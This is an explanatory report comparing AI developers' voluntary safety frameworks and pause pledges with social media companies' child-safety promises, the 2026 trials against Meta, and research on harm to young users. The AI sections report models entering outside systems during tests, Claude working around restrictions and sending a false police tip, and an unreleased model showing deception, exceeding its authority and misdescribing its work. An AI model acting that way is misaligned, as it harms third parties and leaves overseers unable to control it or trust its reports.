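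| Company | Share of 2023 indicators met, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 points | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 points | C+ |
| Google | 77% | −6 points | C |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 points | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | −29 points | D+ |
| Mistral | Did not sign | −37 points | F |
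| xAI | Did not sign | First scored in 2025, at 14 | F |

The leading companies do much better in the first column than in the last. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether its practices were good enough, so a company could keep all its 2023 promises and still get a C from the institute.

### Rewriting the safety frameworks

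Developers can change their safety frameworks more easily than their other promises. The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

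Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind. Its first framework, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The version that applied until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

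Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, divides the company's safeguards into two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other covers measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both limited to AI powerful enough to double the pace of progress in the field or have a similar effect elsewhere. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the promise ends when it no longer believes it does. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither covers a situation in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which worries critics of the race most. Anthropic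 added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic also expected that no company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone, and RAND, a research organization, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

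The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. That is hard to show from the policy's text. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. But it withdrew much of its promise to pause at about the time the old rules were getting close to having real consequences, which is when such a promise is most useful. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. According to its policy history, it also admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

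Anthropic in effect gave up part of a promise about its actions and promised disclosure instead. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, has outsiders review some of these reports, and commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. METR's criticism of the August 2026 report came from one of the outside reviews.

The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, although Anthropic can argue that it has kept that promise because it decides for itself which risks are intolerable. The latest version found, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, still includes the section on competitors.

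Outsiders know about Anthropic's smaller lapses mainly because the company reports them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody outside would have noticed a three-day delay, so the disclosure counts in favor of self-reporting. But Anthropic responded by doubling the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter set of protections, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

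OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version allowed it to release a model rated "high risk" once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

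OpenAI said the frontier can shift when a rival acts, the logic being that holding back does little good once someone else has released something equally dangerous. Those conditions are stricter than most accounts of the change suggest, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch said the new document was clearly better than the old one, partly because it dealt with the risks of models that OpenAI uses internally. But it still called the document underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially on models that pursue their own aims.

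The institute's experts found that earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework had contained pause commitments and that the company had since "effectively voided" them. The company also widened the framework to cover manipulation by AI, misaligned models and models used internally. The experts thought all the developers took the position that they need not apply their rules strictly if competitors do not apply similar ones.

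Such conditions are not always a step backward, because two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each promises to be careful as long as the other is. Anthropic's second situation works roughly like that. OpenAI's clause instead lets the company relax when a rival is careless. If every developer has a clause like OpenAI's, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

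### Missing reports and a missed deadline

The 2023 signatories had promised system cards for significant new models, but in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a copy of the article at *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). TechCrunch also reported that Google had been slow to publish its safety reports.

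OpenAI's answer was consistent with a promise limited to significant models, but it depended on OpenAI deciding which models were significant. GPT-4.1 was a successor to GPT-4, one of the models the 2023 commitments used as benchmarks, so readers could reasonably have expected a report.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to judge because it had a deadline. By June 2026, sixteen months after that deadline, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai largely defers to government guidance, which the institute's experts called "complete passivity". Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and the experts found that its leaders tended to play down the risks. Both companies received poor grades but have faced no other penalty.

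A developer can also publish a framework that does not work. xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the experts found nothing in it that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and they judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Models that entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. The best-known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reported that two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone through outside evaluations and a government preview a few weeks earlier. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

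This case is evidence against relying on self-reporting for early warning. The published information about GPT-5.6 Sol did not prevent the break-in, and the public had no safety report on an unreleased model. Self-reporting was more useful afterward, since outsiders could hardly have known about the second model's role if OpenAI had not described it.

The same weakness affects testing more generally. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model that can break into other people's computers may be dangerous well before its release.

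Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic published this criticism when it could have blamed the faulty setup alone, which is evidence in favor of self-reporting. But British government testers reported a separate case, which shows that outsiders can find incidents missing from a company's own list.

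Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In all, four competing developers admitted to similar failures within a few months, which is more openness than the critics' argument from incentives would predict. These disclosures do not show how many incidents there were. Like the scorecards, a count of disclosures makes a company that looks for problems and reports them appear worse than one that does neither.

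Some incidents happened outside tests of hacking. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that accessed a database in Australia's health system. In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

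One of those cases shows most clearly the weakness of self-reporting, which works only as fast as the developer's own monitoring. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, and without Anthropic's report the police might never have learned where it came from. But a false tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person during those two months.

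Arab News reported that worries about AI grew after someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that the industry was moving faster than its safety reviews allowed.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI also slowed down twice in 2026, somewhat to its own disadvantage. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which the company had promised that any model at that level would need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

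OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It later wrote that it had also stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back a large training run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

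This is good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does even when a rival does not follow. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the break-in and the evidence about Astra had both made its work on safeguards more urgent. The record is weaker in that OpenAI alone decided when the new safeguards were good enough to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical.

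OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and described stronger protections against misuse. The pause had delayed the model by weeks but not stopped it, as the framework allowed.

The second decision went further, with OpenAI confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. Cyprus Mail reported that the model had also shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that it had tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks.

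The best evidence for self-regulation in the 2026 record is that OpenAI found a problem in its own tests and gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference, when a new product would have been especially useful. No regulator is known to have ordered it to do so.

Commercial considerations made the decision to hold the model back easier, though. A model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and had reached the company's highest danger level. OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards, and it may have been right both to sell that model and to hold back the less obedient one.

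The cancellation also shows how little outsiders can verify even when a company does the right thing. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI then confirmed it. OpenAI had set the standard and run the tests, and customers never got to try the model.

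## What social media companies promised and did about young users

AI developers have been making public safety promises for a little over three years. Social media companies have been making promises about children since 2008, so researchers, regulators and juries have had much longer to check them. The platforms are regulated on privacy but almost unregulated on safety, though critics of the AI accord tend to describe them as an unregulated industry.

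### Two laws and the gap between them

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of what other people post there. Someone defamed by a letter in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the user.

Congress meant Section 230 partly to encourage self-regulation. In 1995 a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, in part because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling meant that a company that moderated its site took a bigger legal risk than one that didn't. Section 230 removed that risk and protected companies that took down offensive material in good faith, but it did not require them to remove anything.

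Courts then applied it to claims about safety as well as speech. In 2006 a 19-year-old man sexually assaulted a 14-year-old girl he had met through MySpace, the leading social network of the time. She had joined at 13 by claiming to be 18, and her mother argued that MySpace should have checked her age. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in May 2008 because it saw it as an attempt to hold MySpace liable for what its users had said to each other.

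The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information if they are aimed at children or actually know that a user is under 13. The FTC enforces the act, sometimes with large penalties. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without consent while telling toy makers how popular it was with children.

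But the words "actually knows" gave companies a reason not to find out. Most platforms banned children under 13 and asked new users for their date of birth. A child who entered a false year got an account, and the company could say it hadn't known. In 2023, states suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleged that it knew more than half of its under-13 users had lied about their age when they signed up, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023).

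COPPA also lets industry groups write their own self-regulatory guidelines, and a company that follows guidelines approved by the FTC counts as complying with the act. In 2014 one of these groups, TRUSTe, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks behind its privacy seals. In 2021 the FTC removed another, Aristotle International, from its list of approved groups after FTC staff raised concerns that Aristotle was not monitoring its members closely enough.

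Neither law imposed any duty toward users aged 13 to 17 or addressed design features that keep people scrolling. The Senate tried to fill the gap in July 2024 by passing two bills, 91 to 3. According to Turner Lee, one would have created a duty of care toward minors and let them switch off addictive features, and the other would have extended privacy protection to users under 17. The House did not vote on either before that Congress ended. Until the states sued, then, any protection a 14-year-old had from an app's design came mostly from the company that ran it.

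### The promises, and what outsiders found

On January 14, 2008, MySpace signed a joint statement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. The company promised to make teenagers' profiles private by default, to let parents submit a child's email address so that nobody could open an account with it, to answer complaints about inappropriate content within 72 hours, and to organise a task force on verifying users' ages. Texas refused to sign because MySpace had not agreed to verify ages itself. Facebook made a similar deal that May.

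The task force, run from Harvard's Berkman Center, concluded a year later that no available technology would solve the problem. Some of the attorneys general complained that it had played down the danger from predators. Nobody appointed an outsider to check whether MySpace was keeping its other promises. But Connecticut's attorney general used a subpoena in early 2009 to obtain the names of about 90,000 registered sex offenders whom MySpace had found among its users and removed, about 40,000 more than the company had previously acknowledged.

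Europe provides a better test of voluntary commitments. In February 2009, seventeen companies, including Facebook, MySpace and Google, signed the Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU. Their promises included protecting minors' privacy and making abuse easy to report, and each company wrote its own declaration of how it would comply. The European Commission then paid independent researchers to check the sites against the declarations, partly by opening accounts as minors and sending in requests for help.

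The first results, in February 2010, showed that only 40 percent of the companies limited under-18s' profiles to friends by default, and only a third answered users who asked for help. In June 2011 the Commission published tests of 14 sites, of which only two, MySpace and Bebo, made minors' profiles visible only to approved contacts by default. The two rounds covered different sites, so the figures don't prove that things got worse. But two years after promising to look after young users' privacy, most signatories had not adopted this obvious protection.

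MySpace was on that short list, which suggests it took its 2008 promise seriously, at least on default settings. By then, though, most of its users had left for Facebook, which was not on the list. Facebook later bought Instagram, which did not make new accounts private by default for under-16s until July 2021, thirteen years after MySpace had agreed to do so for its teenage users. The Commission responded to the failed tests by announcing another voluntary coalition in December 2011.

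In the United States, companies made some promises just before hearings. Instagram launched "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to close the app, on December 7, 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to a Senate committee. He proposed an industry body to set standards for age checks and parental controls, and said companies should have to meet them to earn some of their Section 230 protection. In August 2024 Turner Lee was still recommending that the industry set up an independent body like this. When Mosseri took the stand in 2026, the states accused him of promoting Take a Break in public when very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

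TikTok's records are more revealing because they include how the company measured success. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. Kentucky sued the company the next year, and faulty redactions in the complaint let reporters read passages meant to stay secret. TikTok's tests had found that the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent", and the company planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok. TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

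Lina Khan claimed that Meta's self-governance was meant to put off regulation. These records come close to proving the same about TikTok. They cover only one feature, but it is hard to see much other value in a tool that saved 90 seconds a day.

In September 2024, Instagram began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can message the user, filter sensitive material and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

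A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tested the company's safety tools for teenagers with academics from New York University and Northeastern University and several campaign groups. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), they reported that 30 of the 47 tools were substantially ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as Meta had described. Instagram's search box still suggested terms connected with suicide and eating disorders to an account registered as a teenager's.

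Béjar and the campaigners were not neutral, and he later testified against Meta. But anyone can open a test account and repeat the searches, and Reuters got similar results in some of its own tests. Meta said the report misrepresented its work and that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Outsiders cannot check Meta's figures.

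### What the companies knew

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied before she left. In a 2020 presentation, researchers reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

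Facebook answered that the Journal had misread its research. The survey had asked about each problem only among girls who already had it, and on 11 of the 12 issues, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of them said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The exception was body image. This is a fair point about what the slides prove, and the bluntest slide had left out that only girls with the problem were asked. It is a weaker defence of the company's silence, since parents might have wanted to know about the body image result.

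The 2026 trials produced much more evidence. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes internal Meta documents from 2018 to 2023, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered along with weeks of testimony. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation, *Teen Fundamentals*, drew on nearly 80 Meta studies. It described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward because their brains were immature, and included a graphic linking fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

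Other documents concerned predators. In a June 2019 review, staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the friend-suggestion feature People You May Know had led to 80 percent of the improper connections between adults and minors.

An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Meta's lawyers entered the presentation as evidence. The figure partly supports Meta's case, because more than four in five of these users showed no such signs, but Meta had it and did not give it to parents.

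According to a brief by school districts suing the platforms, unsealed in November 2025, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says the method was flawed, which may be true, because people who know they are in such an experiment can guess its purpose. Scientists have similar arguments about the published research on social media and mental health.

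**Accounts of children under 13.** Meta's rules ban children under 13, and the company lets anyone report a child's account. The states' 2023 complaint, later partly unsealed, alleged that Meta received more than 1.1 million such reports about Instagram between early 2019 and mid-2023 and disabled only a fraction of the accounts. In 2021 it received more than 402,000 reports and disabled fewer than 164,000 accounts for being under age. The complaint also quoted an internal estimate that 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015.

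Some reports are presumably mistakes or pranks, and several can concern the same child, so Meta did not have to delete 402,000 accounts. But the states also alleged that it ignored reports about accounts with no photos or biography, which would have made children with nearly empty profiles the least likely to lose their accounts. The case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

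Meta publishes regular safety reports, much as frontier AI developers publish system cards. Its Community Standards Enforcement Reports estimate how much of what people see breaks Meta's rules. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views on Instagram. In an internal survey that year, which Béjar helped design, more than a quarter of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past seven days, and about 8 percent said they had been the target.

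Both numbers can be correct. At 0.05 percent, one view in 2,000 is of bullying, and a heavy user may see 2,000 posts in a week. The survey also asked about anything users considered bullying, whether or not it broke Meta's rules. Still, a parent who read only the public figure would have thought bullying was very rare. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for New Mexico, testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. Biedscheid found that the reports were too hard to locate on Meta's sites and were not enough to correct what the company had told the public.

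Meta has generally responded by accusing its opponents of cherry-picking, as it did with the states' complaint in 2023 and the school districts' brief in 2025. In October 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the company stood by its record and had been building safety tools for more than a decade, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*.

This reply has some merit. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst documents out of millions of pages, and a company that studies the harm its product does will produce more damaging documents than one that doesn't. But the reply was stronger in 2021, when the public had seen only leaked slides. Meta has since lost two trials in New Mexico, lasting about ten weeks in total, in which it could give the jury and the judge all the context it wanted.

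### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

The first case by an individual to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March. Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. To get around Section 230, her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than anything users had posted, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

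New Mexico won two separate cases, the first in two stages, so news reports have given different totals of $375 million, $567 million, $942 million and $25 billion. Each figure is accurate for some aspect of the cases.

New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta began in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times by misleading people about risks to the young, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. Judge Biedscheid had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024.

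In August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal category that covers things like a polluting factory, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people. The two sums total $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

The $25 billion penalty comes from a suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and is unrelated to child safety. In September, a different jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about how it handled users' data, committing more than 43 million violations. The law would have supported a penalty of over $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion on October 21, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. KRWG's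 *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that Meta had argued for $3.4 billion at most.

Both New Mexico juries punished Meta for what it had told the public. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's words but not for its own. Meta's public assurances about safety, which no law had required, became the basis of a case against it.

The largest child-safety case never reached a verdict. *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes how an appeals court threw out Meta's last attempt to stop the trial on Section 230 grounds. The states' trial then opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. Meta settled eight days later, still denying the allegations, and the judge approved the deal within hours.

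Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years in a settlement with 51 attorneys general, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). They represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Associated Press reported a total of up to $18 billion (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), and some reports named only New Mexico and Florida as holdouts. Texas is also missing from California's list, so a separate deal with Texas might explain both differences. Not all of the money is for harm to teenagers, since $459 million settles six states' Cambridge Analytica suits.

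| Case | Finding | Amount | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both companies negligent | $6 million | Meta has appealed; YouTube said it would |
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Jury found deception; judge found a public nuisance | $942 million | Meta said it would appeal the jury's verdict |
| 47 states and others against Meta | None; Meta denied the claims | Up to $17 billion over ten years | Settled, with court approval |
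| New Mexico against Meta, privacy | Jury found deception | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

These sums are mostly modest for Meta. It made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), so the child-safety judgment in New Mexico would cost it less than six days' profit. The multistate settlement would cost at most $1.7 billion a year, or about ten days' profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the settlement was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". Only the privacy penalty, at around five months' profit, is large enough that the prospect of it might have changed a decision, and Meta may yet get it reduced.

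### The design changes

The settlement will probably affect teenagers more through its design rules than through its payments. Users under 18 have a default limit of two hours a day and are blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Instagram and Facebook must hold back notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes from minors, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for them, and offer a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access and can report concerns directly to the attorneys general, which goes beyond what the 2026 accord requires for auditors of AI developers.

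The two-hour daily limit applies whatever Meta's rivals do, but if other platforms agree to similar rules, it falls to one hour, the overnight block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta pays more. OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, allows looser safeguards when a competitor is careless. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not responded publicly when Meta called on them to follow.

Engstrom thought some of these changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. Others saw the deal as too narrow. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, written for the privacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) argued that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so a design that holds their attention is the business model "working as intended". If she is right, Meta will have an incentive to look for new features that hold their attention and that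 the settlement doesn't mention.

Biedscheid's order in New Mexico is similar in content. He agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations encourage addictive use, but he did not restrict them. These features determine how the app presents other people's posts, so restricting them risked violating Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to put one company at a severe disadvantage when its competitors were not in court, especially as teenagers would move to another app.

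COPPA, a law meant to protect children under 13, made it harder for companies to identify them. To tell whether a user is 12 or 13, a company needs data about the child, and the act restricts collecting it. Gioino (2026), in *Trump's FTC backs off social media regulation*, reported that the FTC had said in February that it would let companies collect such data to check ages without a parent's consent. Biedscheid replied, in effect, that the FTC could change its mind and that the underlying rule was still in place.

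The remaining measures were largely ones Meta had proposed. The judge ordered the company to ask for proof of age from accounts it suspects belong to children under 13, and to mark those accounts for deletion if it receives none within 30 days. He capped minors' use at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. He also ordered Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, after noting the company's "exasperated surprise" that users had misused the chatbots. He refused to appoint a monitor.

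Biedscheid credited Meta with making "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents while the lawsuit was under way. The dates support him, since Meta introduced Teen Accounts eleven months after the states sued and nine months after New Mexico did. The lawsuits probably played a part, though a defender of self-regulation could call the improvements voluntary because no court had yet ordered them. Under his order, Meta cannot weaken these minimum protections for five years unless the state or the court agrees, so promises it could once have withdrawn at will are now legal duties in New Mexico.

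KANW (2026) reported that Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online. The New Mexico Department of Justice's newsletter, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, quoted him as saying that a courtroom can punish what has happened but "Only a law can stop it from happening again".

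The five-year period in New Mexico pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the protections there could take more than five years to run their course. The multistate settlement does not directly affect thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In Los Angeles, Meta settled with two more teenagers in October, one of them after jury selection had begun, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to stand trial. The next two teenagers due for trial after Kaley had already settled or dropped their claims, as had the first school district. These settlements spare the companies further verdicts and mean that fewer internal documents will come out in court.

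## How strong the evidence is that social media harmed young users

The trials and leaked documents leave open how much harm social media did to young users. That is a question for psychologists and economists, who disagree about it. Part of the trouble is that public debate runs together three different claims:

1. Direct harm: some young people suffered identifiable injuries through social media, such as sexual extortion, contact with predators or a stream of posts encouraging self-harm.
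2. Average harm: using social media makes the typical young user more depressed or anxious.
3. The trend: social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2010.

Claims about predators, users' happiness and national trends each need their own evidence, because a predator can use an app that is harmless to most of its users, and an app can make millions of people slightly unhappier without explaining a national trend.

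### Direct harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the best-known book blaming social media for young people's distress. Haidt and Rausch write in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) that they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents suffer direct harms on the major platforms every year.

Much of the evidence that social media harmed young users comes from the companies. In 2022 Snap, which owns Snapchat, was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's sexual images. An employee thought these were a small fraction of the cases because victims were embarrassed to report them. In a survey that Arturo Béjar led at Instagram, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the past week.

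The national totals are much less reliable. Haidt and Rausch apply the 13 percent to 39 million young Americans and get 5.7 million victims a week, but the multiplication gives about 5.1 million. The 39 million are also 10- to 19-year-olds who use any platform, while the survey covered younger teenagers on Instagram. Nobody knows the true figure, though it could be far lower and still be alarming.

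Direct harm is the easiest of the three claims to establish, because a victim can often identify the message and the person who sent it. It is harder to know how many victims would have met the same person some other way. That doubt matters less when the platform made the introduction, and Meta found internally that its friend suggestions had led to many improper contacts between adults and minors.

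### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

To measure average harm, researchers have to work out how users would have felt without social media, and comparing heavy and light users is not enough to do that. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, which Haidt and Rausch cite, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. But depression may lead teenagers to use social media heavily, and an unhappy home could cause both.

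Facebook's early history offers a way around this problem. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted one group of colleges after another before opening to the general public in September 2006. Until then, students needed a college email address to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

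"Social Media and Mental Health" compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that had not. Suppose depression rose by three percentage points at the first group and by one at the second. The method would attribute the extra two points to Facebook, assuming that depression would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both groups. More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, so the researchers also allowed for different steady trends. In a separate check, they compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

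"Social Media and Mental Health", a study of Facebook's rollout across US colleges, found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) The paper calculated that this was equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent.

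Twenty extra cases in 1,000 is a large increase for a college counselling service, even though the change for a typical student is small. The effects were strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits made them more prone to mental illness, and those students also became more likely to receive a diagnosis or take antidepressants. Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was students comparing themselves unfavorably with others. Part of their evidence is that Facebook did more harm to students who lived off campus, who missed more of the social life they saw online.

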